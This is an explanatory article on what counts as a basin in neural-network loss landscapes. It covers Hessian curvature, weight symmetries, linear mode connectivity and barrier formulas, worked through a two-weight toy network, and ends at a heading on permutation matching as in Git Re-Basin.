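# What Counts as a Basin in a Neural Network's Loss Landscape

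## What is a basin, and why is the word unclear for neural networks?

A basin is a region of a neural network's possible weight settings around a low point in its error. The word comes from a picture of training as a descent through a landscape. Researchers use it to compare trained networks, as when two copies "lie in the same basin", and to describe a single training run, as when a network "changes basin" late in training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, remark that the literature often uses the word loosely, for any area where the error is fairly low. This matters because two networks can share a basin in one sense of the word but not in another, even when everyone agrees on the measurements.

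### The landscape and its parts

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Together, the weights form the parameter vector θ, a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with those weights does on its data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves θ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In practice, each step uses a small random sample of the training examples, so the descent is noisy.

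A critical point is a parameter vector where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. It is a minimum if no nearby point has lower loss, and a saddle if the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Near a minimum θ*, the shape of the landscape depends to leading order on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its principal directions. Near the minimum, the loss rises like a parabola along directions with positive eigenvalues. Along directions with zero eigenvalues, it rises more slowly or not at all, and the minimum is called degenerate. For example, w⁴ has zero curvature at its only minimum, w = 0, whereas a function of two weights that ignores one of them has a whole line of minima.

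The low-loss region is the set of all parameter vectors whose loss is at or below a chosen threshold. A barrier is the amount by which the loss rises along a path between two networks, relative to a stated baseline at the endpoints. The word "basin" is unclear mostly because these definitions depend on which threshold and which path are chosen.

### Three everyday meanings

Sometimes "basin" means a bowl around a single minimum. The forum post *Hessian and Basin volume* calculates the volume of such a bowl. If every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, the loss near the minimum is a paraboloid. In a direction with curvature h, the loss rises by T at a distance of √(2T/h) from the minimum, so the region of parameter space where the loss has risen by less than T is an ellipsoid. Its volume is proportional to 1/√(det H), where det H is the product of the eigenvalues, so broad bowls, which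 have small curvatures, have large volumes.

Elsewhere, "basin" means a connected piece of the low-loss region. Two networks are in the same basin if some path between them never rises above the loss threshold, whatever the curvature. *Model Merging* (2026) explains, in a review of work on joining trained networks, that if the whole region is connected, the landscape cannot break up into isolated bad valleys.

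The third usage comes from the study of dynamical systems, where a basin of attraction is the set of starting points that flow to one minimum. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023), which concerns the settings of a learning method rather than a network's weights, defines it as all configurations from which a local search ends at a given optimum. Because this definition includes the search procedure, two optimisers can have different basins on the same landscape.

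For an isolated quadratic minimum, there is no need to choose between the meanings of "basin". The ellipsoid below the loss threshold is the bowl, it is a single connected piece of the low-loss region, and gradient descent with small enough steps leads from every point in it to the centre. *Hessian and Basin volume* combines these meanings by defining the basin as the region from which descent leads to the minimum and where the loss is below a threshold. This works when all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive, but in deep networks, as the post points out, some are usually zero. The determinant is then zero, so the volume formula divides by zero and the ellipsoid becomes infinitely long.

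### Where the flat directions come from

Many parameter vectors give exactly the same function. In a network with one layer of hidden units, the intermediate nodes between input and output, reordering the units along with their incoming and outgoing weights does not change the output. A layer of 10 hidden units therefore has 10!, or 3,628,800, orderings that all compute the same function. Sign flips add more copies. If a unit's response is odd, meaning that flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output, then flipping the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights together also leaves the function unchanged. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues stress in *Deep Networks on Toroids* that two networks can therefore look very distant in parameter space although they are identical in function.

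Permutations and sign flips are discrete, so by themselves they produce many separate copies of a minimum, but rescaling is continuous. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. As c varies, the parameter vector traces a curve of constant loss. A ReLU network with even one unit whose weights are not all zero therefore has no isolated minimum, unless the loss penalises the size of the weights.

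Redundant units join the separate copies of a minimum. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) consider a network with smooth activations that needs exactly r hidden units to reach zero loss and can do so in only one way, up to reordering. At width r, its minima are r! isolated points. If we add a unit with an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights have no effect, so they can change gradually until they equal those of a working unit. The two units then respond identically and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so the outgoing weight can shift gradually from the old unit to the new one, leaving the old unit as the spare. Repeating this process can put the units in any order without the loss ever rising. For r = 3, the three-unit network has six isolated minima, while the minima of the four-unit network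 form 60 flat pieces, all joined together. The result extends to deeper networks with one extra unit in each layer.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet treats the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks as the obvious reason they are singular models, in which different parameter vectors can give the same function. But he finds this reason rather boring, and he thinks the word "symmetry" is insufficient to describe the degeneracy that matters in learning.

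One objection to the word "basin", raised in online discussion of singular learning theory, is that it misleadingly suggests a parabola. On this view, neural networks have practically no isolated critical points, and their loss landscapes consist of valleys and ridges. The usual measures of flatness would then also focus on the wrong directions, because degenerate directions, not quadratic ones, dominate how volume grows around a minimum.

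This claim is too strong to hold for every network. The r! minima of Şimşek and colleagues' narrow network are isolated, and Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, who study extremely slow channels in the landscape, also allow that minima may be isolated or lie in flat regions. But these exceptions depend on the architecture, and networks in practical use generally have far more units than their task needs. For those networks, the objection is a serious problem for the definition of a basin as a bowl. It doesn't undermine the definitions of a basin as a connected piece or as a basin of attraction, since neither has to be bowl-shaped.

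### A network with two weights

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no nonlinearity. The hidden unit multiplies the input by a and the output multiplies the result by b, so the network computes abx. Train it to return 1 for the input 1, with squared error, and the loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

Real networks contain the same structure on a larger scale. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that two of the weight matrices in a transformer's attention heads affect the output only through their product.

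The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, a hyperbola with two separate curves, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The network computes the same function at every point on both curves. The Hessian at each of these points has eigenvalues 0 and 2(a² + b²), and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve. The other eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, ½), so the trough is about twice as sharply curved at (2, ½) even though the function is the same.

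Under gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, a² − b² never changes, so the only starting points that reach (1, 1) are those with a = b > 0, a ray of zero area. The basin of attraction of every other minimum is also a curve with zero area. However, the points that flow to *some* minimum on the positive curve fill the entire half-plane a + b > 0. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) formally defines a basin as a closed convex set within which the low-loss region is connected at every threshold and every local minimum is global. The half-plane meets this definition once its edge is included.

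On the straight line between two minima (p, 1/p) and (q, 1/q), the loss is highest at the midpoint, where it equals ((p − q)²/4pq)². Both endpoints have zero loss, so this maximum is also the barrier.

| Pair of minima | Peak on the straight line | Lowest possible peak on any path |
|---|---|---|
| (2, ½) and (1, 1) | 0.016 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (½, 2) | 0.016 | 0 |
| (2, ½) and (½, 2) | 0.316 | 0 |
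| (10, 1/10) and (1/10, 10) | about 600 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 |

The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) lie on one curve of perfect solutions, so a path along the curve connects them at zero loss. The straight line between them leaves the curve, and at its midpoint (1.25, 1.25) the product is 1.5625 instead of 1. Choosing points farther out along the curve can make the rise in loss arbitrarily large. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* that, in the much wider class of networks with a rescaling symmetry between their last two layers, two minima in one connected piece can have an arbitrarily high barrier on the straight line between them. The construction needs very large weights, and bounding the weights limits how high a barrier rescaling can produce.

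Suppose a researcher says two networks share a basin if the loss on the straight line between them never exceeds 0.05. Then (2, ½) shares a basin with (1, 1), and (1, 1) shares one with (½, 2), but (2, ½) and (½, 2) do not share one. "Same basin" is not transitive under this test, so the test cannot sort networks into separate groups, as the word "basin" suggests it should. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) defines basins over whole sets of networks instead of pairs, and requires the loss to stay low at every weighted average of the set. In the example, each of the two close pairs meets this condition, but the three points together do not. The point (1, 1) therefore belongs to two overlapping basins, which is consistent but not much like basins in geography.

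The pair (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fails for a different reason. Any continuous path from a positive a to a negative one must pass through a = 0, where the loss is exactly 1. With a threshold below 1, the low-loss region consists of two separate bands. At a threshold of 1, they merge at the origin, an isolated saddle point. Yet the two networks compute the same function, and reversing both signs turns one into the other.

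Zhao and colleagues show that in a linear network with l layers, square weight matrices and full-rank data, the minima form 2^(l−1) separate pieces at any width, so widening the network does not by itself connect them. Architecture can change the number of pieces. In a three-layer network of width one, adding a skip connection, which carries the input past a layer, reduces the number from four to three. In a two-layer network with at least two hidden units, swapping two of them moves a minimum from one piece to the other. With a single hidden unit, no swap is possible, so only the sign flip moves a minimum between pieces.

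Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights, restores the bowls. Adding (μ/2)(a² + b²) with a small positive μ leaves only two minima, at a = b = ±√(1 − μ/2), where the curvature along the old trough is 2μ instead of zero. Whether this tiny network has isolated basins or endless ones therefore depends on a term that many descriptions of training mention only in passing.

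### Four definitions and a question

Four definitions do most of the work in the research literature:

- Two networks are in one basin if the loss stays low along the straight line between them, a property that researchers call linear mode connectivity.
- They are in one basin if that line stays low once a matching algorithm has reordered the hidden units of one network to correspond to those of the other.
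- They are in one basin if any continuous path, straight or curved, joins them inside the low-loss region.
- They belong together if they share a degenerate structure, which singular learning theory measures with the local learning coefficient, an exponent for how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero.

The choice matters most when asking whether a late transition changes the basin. A late transition is a qualitative change in what a network does, or how it does it, long after training has begun. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and, many steps later, begins to answer unseen ones correctly. There is evidence that basins are settled well before such a point. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) describes networks that share roughly the first 10% of training, then see the data in different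 orders, and still end with negligible loss along the line between them. But Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained language model many times on the same data and clustered the resulting models by the straight-line barriers between them. Most runs settled deeper into their cluster, but some near the boundary drifted towards the other cluster late in training. If a network's basin is fixed early and its behaviour changes late, either the change happens inside the basin or the two statements use the word differently.

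## Are two networks in one basin when the straight line between them stays low?

The evidence that a network's basin is settled early relies on the straight-line definition, which is easy to test because it requires no search for a path. A researcher takes the parameter vectors θ₁ and θ₂ of two trained networks, computes (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ for a range of values of α between 0 and 1, and measures how well the network performs with each result as its weights.

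### The sibling test

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this definition to ask whether the randomness of training decides which minimum a network reaches. The randomness comes from the order of the training examples and from augmentation, the random alteration of images during training. The test has five steps:

1. Train a network from random initial weights for k steps and save the checkpoint.
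2. Make two copies of the checkpoint.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random data order and augmentation. These are the sibling runs.
4. Measure the error, the share of images classified wrongly, at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished siblings.
5. Subtract the mean error of the two siblings from the highest error on the line.

Frankle and colleagues count a barrier under 2% as no barrier, a margin that allows for noise and matches the small rises earlier researchers had found along curved low-loss paths. They average over three initialisations with three runs each and repeat the test for many values of k, the step at which the copies are made. Copies made at the last step are identical, so their barrier is zero, and the interesting result is how early in training the copies can be made without a barrier between them.

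| Network | Training images | Earliest fork with no barrier in test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Initialisation |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Step 1,000, or 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000, or 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photographs) | Epoch 28, or 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18, or 20% |

When the fork is at initialisation, every network except LeNet has a barrier so high that error on the line between the siblings rises to that of random guessing, even though both siblings are accurate.

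Later forks might have lower barriers for two trivial reasons. The first is that the siblings have less time to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training the copies for the full number of steps whatever the value of k, with the learning-rate schedule restarted, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. The second is that the siblings might end up so close together that any smooth landscape would look convex between them. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a thesis that reprints joint work from 2022, found that the finished siblings are about as far from each other, to within an order of magnitude, as they are from the point where they forked.

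### What later tests changed

The percentages in the table are for particular image classifiers and training settings, and they also depend on whether error is measured on training or test data. With training error, ResNet-50 becomes stable later than it does with test error, and Inception-v3 does not become stable at any fork that Frankle and colleagues tried.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the randomness from the sibling test. Both copies see the same examples in the same order and differ only by a small perturbation to one copy's weights at the fork. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks, but the same change later was not. So siblings can separate without training noise. A large enough perturbation also separates networks that ordinary training noise no longer separates, so whether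 a network has settled into a basin depends on the size of the disturbance.

Using wider and shallower networks, and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, reduced but did not eliminate training's sensitivity near initialisation. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. But Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable when fine-tuned on a new task, so more training does not always fix a network more firmly in a basin.

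Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of a network with the same initial weights and random order, but on separate halves of the data. With small batches of 32 examples, the deeper networks generally ended with a barrier between the two copies, while networks with one hidden layer did not. Larger batches or smaller learning rates reduced the barriers and could remove them.

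Whether the line between two given networks stays low depends only on the landscape, but the step after which siblings reliably end up connected also depends on the optimiser, the data and the size of the disturbance. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the general pattern on a larger network, a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100. But sharing an early checkpoint does not guarantee that two networks will be connected, and *AlphaWiSE* (2026), which averages checkpoints of models trained on a sequence of tasks, recommends measuring the barrier for each pair.

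Hepburn and colleagues also show that a flat test loss can mislead. They trained networks with three hidden layers from different initialisations and interpolated between them. The training loss had a clear barrier, and training accuracy fell by about 80% along the line, but the test loss had only a flat stretch in the same place. The endpoints were so overfitted that their test loss was already high, and averaging the weights undid some of the overfitting, which offset the rise. In another experiment, on satellite images, the barrier in test loss was close to zero although the networks on the line lost up to 15% in precision. The training loss is the right measure for a claim about the landscape in which training takes place, and Kwok and colleagues use it.

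A single number also doesn't show the shape of the curve. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) interpolated between independently trained networks after reordering the hidden units of one to match the other. Accuracy rose slightly near each end, by about 0.2 percentage points in ResNet-20s 16 times the standard width, then dropped towards the middle. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no such gain.

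### Where the ridge between siblings comes from

*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* illustrates how barriers arise by comparing training to going down a mountainside with ridges of various heights. Siblings that fork near the top may go down on opposite sides of a high ridge. Those that fork lower down are already on the same side of it, so only smaller ridges can separate them.

Singh and colleagues forked a ResNet-20 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 and measured the error on the line between the resulting siblings throughout training. After a fork at initialisation, a wide ridge separated the siblings the whole time. After a fork at epoch 1 or 2, the siblings at first descended together, but a lower ridge appeared between them within 10 to 20 epochs and remained until the end. After a fork at epoch 15, there was only a bump. The separation that produces a barrier at convergence is therefore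 visible much earlier in training.

The paper also derives a formula for the height of the barrier. Let d = θ₂ − θ₁ be the difference between the finished siblings, and let H₁ and H₂ be their Hessians. Expand the loss to second order around each sibling, where the slope is zero, and average the two expansions with weights 1 − α and α. The loss on the line then exceeds the weighted average of the endpoint losses by

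B(α) ≈ ½ α(1 − α) dᵀ[αH₁ + (1 − α)H₂]d

By this formula, the barrier is high when the siblings are far apart in directions where the loss curves sharply. Distant siblings can have no barrier between them if they differ only in flat directions. Singh and colleagues report that the formula's predictions are reasonably close to the measured barriers for ResNet-20.

The formula is probably best treated as a rough estimate. In the two-weight landscape (ab − 1)², it predicts a barrier of 1.266 between (2, ½) and (½, 2), but the true value is 0.316. The prediction is four times too high for every pair of minima in that landscape, however close they are. It is also four times too high in the paper's own illustration, the curve (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)², where the peak between the two minima has height 1 but the formula gives 4. Moving the minima closer together does not fix this because the slope is zero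 at both, which forces the curvature term to shrink at least as fast as the error term that the formula neglects.

Yunis found no sign that a network crosses into a convex region when its siblings start to end up connected, as the mountainside picture might suggest. He tracked the ratio of the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue to its largest, which is negative when the loss curves downwards in some direction, and checked whether the loss was convex between two possible next updates. The ratio stayed slightly negative throughout training, and the loss between the updates was convex almost everywhere. Neither changed visibly when linear connectivity began. Yunis concludes that siblings separate into different regions gradually.

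His later chapters propose a different explanation, based on the directions that each weight matrix amplifies most, its top singular vectors. These settle early in training, and linearly connected siblings share a few of them. Runs that have the same data order after the fork but no shared early training are not linearly connected and do not share these directions. This correlation does not establish that the shared directions keep the loss low along the line.

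### Two formulas for the barrier

Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the endpoint errors from the peak. Written for loss, with θ_α for the weighted average (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, their formula is

B_mean = max_α L(θ_α) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

A second formula, which *REPAIR* (2022) attributes to Entezari and colleagues, compares each point on the path with a straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses:

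B_chord = max_α { L(θ_α) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)] }

Juneja et al. and Kwok et al. use the second formula, while Hepburn et al. use the first. The two formulas are identical when the endpoints have equal losses, as siblings that have finished training roughly do. Kiss et al. state the first formula only for that case.

Checkpoints from before and after a late transition can have very different losses. Suppose the loss is 2.0 at one and 0.5 at the other, and falls steadily along the line between them. The mean of the endpoint losses is 1.25 and the highest loss is 2.0, so B_mean is 0.75. B_chord is 0 because the loss never rises above the straight line joining the endpoint losses. B_mean is always at least half the difference between the endpoint losses, because the peak is at least as high as the worse endpoint. Any large improvement in loss therefore registers as a barrier under B_mean,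 even if the loss falls all the way along the line.

The second formula also has a weakness when the loss stays high for most of the distance along the line and then drops. A third version, in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), measures only how far the loss rises above the worse endpoint. The table compares all three for endpoint losses of 2.0 and 0.5.

| Loss along the line | Peak minus mean | Peak excess over the joining line | Rise above the worse endpoint |
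|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at 2.0 for nine-tenths of the way, then falls steadily to 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Rises steadily to 3.0 at the midpoint, then falls steadily to 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.0 |

In the second row, a network would not have to climb anywhere on the line, yet B_chord is 1.35. B_chord measures how far the loss departs from convexity, so it is the relevant measure if a basin has to be convex. The rise above the worse endpoint is more relevant if a basin is a region that a network cannot leave without climbing. A claim that a late transition "crossed a barrier" is hard to interpret unless it comes with the barrier formula, and preferably with the whole loss curve.

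Choosing endpoints that perform equally well also reduces the problem. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compares branches of one run, some with a temporary change in weight decay. It uses the first checkpoint from each branch that reaches 95% test accuracy, however long that takes, and uses B_chord on the test loss to remove any remaining difference between the endpoints.

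### Two checkpoints of one run

Researchers also interpolate between an early checkpoint and the final network from the same run. Interpolating between siblings instead tests whether different randomness after the fork would have led training to a different part of the landscape.

Testing the line between two siblings can give a different answer from testing the line between their shared checkpoint and a finished network. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) found that the line from an early checkpoint to the finished network crosses a barrier until about step 2,000 for ResNet-20, step 8,000 for VGG-16 and step 50,000 for ResNet-50. ResNet-20 siblings also become linearly connected at about step 2,000, but VGG-16 siblings become connected at step 1,000. If we fork a VGG-16 at step 4,000, the two siblings end up linearly connected to each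 other, although the line from the fork to either of them should still cross a barrier. The linear basin where the network will end up is therefore settled before the network enters it.

A straight line along which the loss never rises is weak evidence that two networks share a basin if one of them has a very high loss. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) confirms an older observation that, for a small network trained on MNIST, the loss falls steadily from the initial weights to the trained ones. But it falls just as steadily from unrelated random initial weights, so the steady fall cannot show that the trained network has a special connection to its own starting point. In larger image networks, the loss does not always fall steadily, and interpolating the weights of one block of layers at a time can raise the loss for some blocks and lower it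 for others.

*Trajectory Soup* (2026), which studies the middle phase of language-model training, separates interpolation within a branch from interpolation between branches. It first averages checkpoints within each branch, then interpolates between the branch averages, so any further gain comes from combining branches. A study of late transitions needs to make the same distinction. Forking a run before the transition and comparing the siblings afterwards tests whether randomness affects the outcome, but it does not compare the network with an earlier checkpoint from the same run.

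### Basins of more than two networks

"Basin" usually refers to a region that could hold many networks. Linear connection between pairs of networks doesn't define such a region because it isn't transitive, as the landscape (ab − 1)² showed. Requiring every pair in the region to be connected isn't enough either.

Three networks can have zero loss along the straight line between every pair and still have higher loss in the region between all three. Any weighted average of the networks can be written as aθ₁ + bθ₂ + cθ₃, where a, b and c are at least zero and add up to 1. These averages form a triangle with the networks at its corners. If the loss in this triangle is 27abc, it is zero along all three sides, because one of the weights is zero on each side. In the middle, where each weight is one-third, the loss is 1.

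Juneja and colleagues' definition rules this out. A convex set S of parameter vectors is an ε-convex basin if, for any points w₁, …, w_k in S and any non-negative weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1,

L(Σ αᵢwᵢ) ≤ ε + Σ αᵢL(wᵢ)

With ε = 0, this condition means that the loss is convex on S. A larger ε allows bumps up to that height. A group of trained networks forms such a basin if the condition holds throughout their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through three fine-tuned language models and found hills in the middle. The hills were lowest when all three models generalised in the same robust way and highest when the models generalised in different ways.

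The same problem can occur on a single line. If the loss is 1.0 at both ends, 0.1 at one-quarter and three-quarters of the way, and 0.6 at the midpoint, B_chord is zero, but the line passes through two valleys with a ridge of height 0.5 between them. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the convexity gap, the largest B_chord on any part of the line, which is 0.5 here. Hepburn and colleagues found lines that dipped below both endpoints before rising, and also measured the barrier from the bottom of the dip.

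Large convex basins seem to exist for siblings that fork late enough. Yunis trained many siblings from one checkpoint and sampled random weighted averages of their weights, using several networks for CIFAR-10 and one for a regression task. When the siblings forked late enough, nearly every sampled average had a lower training loss than the sibling closest to it, while random perturbations of the siblings almost always raised the loss. The convex hull of the siblings, which is the set of all their weighted averages, extended in as many dimensions as the number of siblings allowed, even with over 300 LeNet siblings. Random sampling could miss a narrow spike in the loss, but it is much stronger evidence of a convex basin than checking pairs of siblings.

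### Do networks in one linear basin behave alike?

Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, many times on each of three tasks. The runs on each task differed only in the order of the data and the random initial weights of the final classification layer. The model judges whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI, whether two questions mean the same thing in QQP, and whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA.

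Models with similar scores on ordinary test data can use different strategies, so the researchers also tested them on diagnostic sets. HANS contains pairs of sentences that share the same words, though the second does not follow from the first, such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". A model that relies on word overlap gets these wrong. PAWS-QQP, the diagnostic set for QQP, reorders the words in a question, which may change its meaning.

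The researchers took the five MNLI models with the best HANS scores and the five with the worst. The models within each group were linearly connected, but barriers separated the two groups. These barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI data, which contains none of the diagnostic sentences. Clustering the models by convexity gap also gave two groups. Models in the larger group were sensitive to syntax but tended to follow shortcuts based on sentence structure, while those in the smaller group treated sentences more like unordered sets of words. A model's cluster predicted its HANS score much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. The clusters also predicted the diagnostic scores of QQP models, and for CoLA models they corresponded to how well the models handled unseen grammatical phenomena.

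This contradicted the expectation, based on Neyshabur and colleagues' work with images, that models fine-tuned from one pretrained network always end up in the same basin. It is less clear that the basin determines the strategy. The two MNLI clusters also differed in their performance on ordinary data, as Juneja and colleagues acknowledge, so cluster membership may partly reflect how well a model learned the task. Models near the edge of the good cluster also behaved a little more like those in the other cluster, so the link is a matter of degree.

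Yunis's results seem to suggest the opposite. For each convex hull of siblings, he counted the training examples that every endpoint classified correctly. When the networks did not fit the training data perfectly, this count was well below the number that a single endpoint got right. It was lower still when he counted across the endpoints of several hulls. Yunis infers that networks in the same convex region can be quite different functions.

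That inference needs a qualification, because requiring every network to be right is a strict test. If 20 networks are each correct on 95% of examples and their mistakes are independent, all 20 are correct on only about 36%. Any two networks in a large group can therefore agree on most examples even if the whole group is correct on only a small share. The small overlap does show that siblings in one basin don't all fail on the same fixed set of hard examples.

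The two studies also measure different kinds of behaviour. Juneja and colleagues tested how models handle unfamiliar sentences designed to reveal a strategy, while Yunis counted individual predictions on the training data. Two models can both ignore word order and still disagree on many examples. The results therefore don't conflict, since models in one linear basin could share a strategy but differ in individual predictions.

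Hepburn and colleagues compared mistakes between pairs of networks, which avoids the problem of large groups. For ResNet-22 on CIFAR-10, two networks from the same linear basin gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of test images and different wrong answers on 4.5%. For networks from different initialisations, the figures were 10.5% and 8.1%. When both networks were wrong, they agreed about 81% of the time within a basin and 56% of the time across basins. Some of the similarity within a basin comes from how the researchers built that group, which was from points on the line between two trained networks. For networks with one hidden layer, the difference was smaller, with agreement of about 60% within a basin and 47% across basins. The parameter vectors of these networks were nearly at right angles even when the networks were linearly connected.

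## Should hidden units be matched up before the comparison?

The straight-line test averages two networks weight by weight, so it combines the first hidden unit of one network with the first hidden unit of the other. But the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary. If two networks have learned the same features but stored them in different units, the average blends unrelated features, and a barrier can appear even though both networks compute the same thing. The second definition of a basin avoids this by allowing one network's units to be reordered to match the other's before averaging.

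### Two orderings of one network

Consider a network with one input, two ReLU hidden units and one output:

f(x) = v₁ ReLU(u₁x) + v₂ ReLU(u₂x)

With (u₁, u₂, v₁, v₂) = (1, −1, 1, 1), the first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, so the network computes the absolute value of x. Swapping the units along with their weights gives (−1, 1, 1, 1), which computes the same function because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, but the parameter vector has moved a distance of √8, or about 2.8. Halfway between the two orderings, both incoming weights are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. If the task is to return 1 for the inputs 1 and −1, both endpoints have zero loss and the midpoint has a squared error of 1. This barrier exists only because the units are numbered differently at the two endpoints, and swapping them back removes it.

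The same operation works in any layer ℓ with weight matrix W_ℓ and biases b_ℓ. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Replacing W_ℓ with PW_ℓ, b_ℓ with Pb_ℓ and W_(ℓ+1) with W_(ℓ+1)Pᵀ leaves the function unchanged. A layer of n units has n! orderings, and multiplying the counts for all hidden layers gives the total for the network. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 4 × 10^3499 orderings.

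### The permutation conjecture

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that these orderings account for the barriers between independently trained networks. Informally, they propose that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the noisy form of gradient descent used in practice, belong to a set S. The hidden units of each network in S can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the line between any two of the networks.

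The formal version states that there is some width h such that, for every feedforward network at least that wide, there exist a set S of solutions and a function Q that assigns an ordering to each member of S, with

B(Q(θ₁)[θ₁], θ₂) ≈ 0 for all θ₁ and θ₂ in S

where B is the barrier measured above the line joining the endpoint losses. An SGD solution must also lie in S with high probability. The conjecture therefore makes no claim about narrow networks, or about minima that SGD is unlikely to reach.

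*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak claim, in which each pair of networks may need its own ordering of hidden units, from a strong claim, in which each network has one ordering that works with all the others. The informal conjecture is the strong claim, but later papers often misquote the formal conjecture as the weak claim.

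The formal version is stronger than either, because it reorders only θ₁ and the ordering can't depend on θ₂. Reordering θ₁ has the same effect on the barrier as applying the reverse reordering to θ₂. Since random initialisation favours no particular order of the units, training is just as likely to produce the reordered θ₂ as θ₂ itself. Taken literally, the formal version would imply that wide networks are usually linearly connected without any matching. The informal version is more useful to test.

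Entezari and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units at random initialisation. For inputs with d dimensions, some ordering of the hidden units makes the averaged network's output differ from the average of the two networks' outputs by at most about h^(−1/(2d+4)), ignoring constants and logarithms. This guarantee is very weak for images, since an MNIST digit has 784 pixels and halving the bound would take 2^1572 times as many units. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks.

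The main evidence that reordering hidden units would remove the loss barriers between independently trained networks is indirect. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, barriers between independent solutions resembled barriers between randomly reordered copies of one solution, and both changed similarly with width and depth. But the same resemblance could arise if independent solutions belonged to several families that no reordering could connect. Direct evidence requires finding reorderings that remove the barriers.

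### How weight matching works

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, look for the ordering π of network B that brings its weights closest to those of network A:

minimise ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖², or equivalently maximise θ_A · π(θ_B)

The two objectives agree because reordering the weights does not change the length of θ_B. With two or more hidden layers, finding the best ordering of all layers together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The orderings depend on one another because the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next.

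However, the problem becomes easy for one layer at a time. Weight matching proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the units of both networks in their given order.
2. Choose a layer and hold the order of every other layer fixed.
3. For each unit i in A and each unit j in B, compute a score. This is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total score. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly.
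5. Repeat for the other layers, in random order, until a full pass changes nothing.

In the absolute-value network, matching each unit to the one in the same position scores 0 and swapping the units scores 4, so the algorithm finds the swap at once. In general, every change the algorithm makes raises θ_A · π(θ_B), and there are finitely many orderings, so it must eventually stop. It may stop at an ordering that is not the best overall but that cannot be improved by reordering any single layer.

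Alternating between layers matters a lot in practice. When Ainsworth and colleagues averaged two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the averaged network was 51% accurate after full weight matching, but only about 7% accurate if they stopped matching after one pass through the layers.

*Git Re-Basin* also tests two matching methods that use the training data. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same examples. The straight-through estimator searches for an ordering of one network's units that lowers the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It gave the best results but took much more computation.

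### Width, training time and a counterexample

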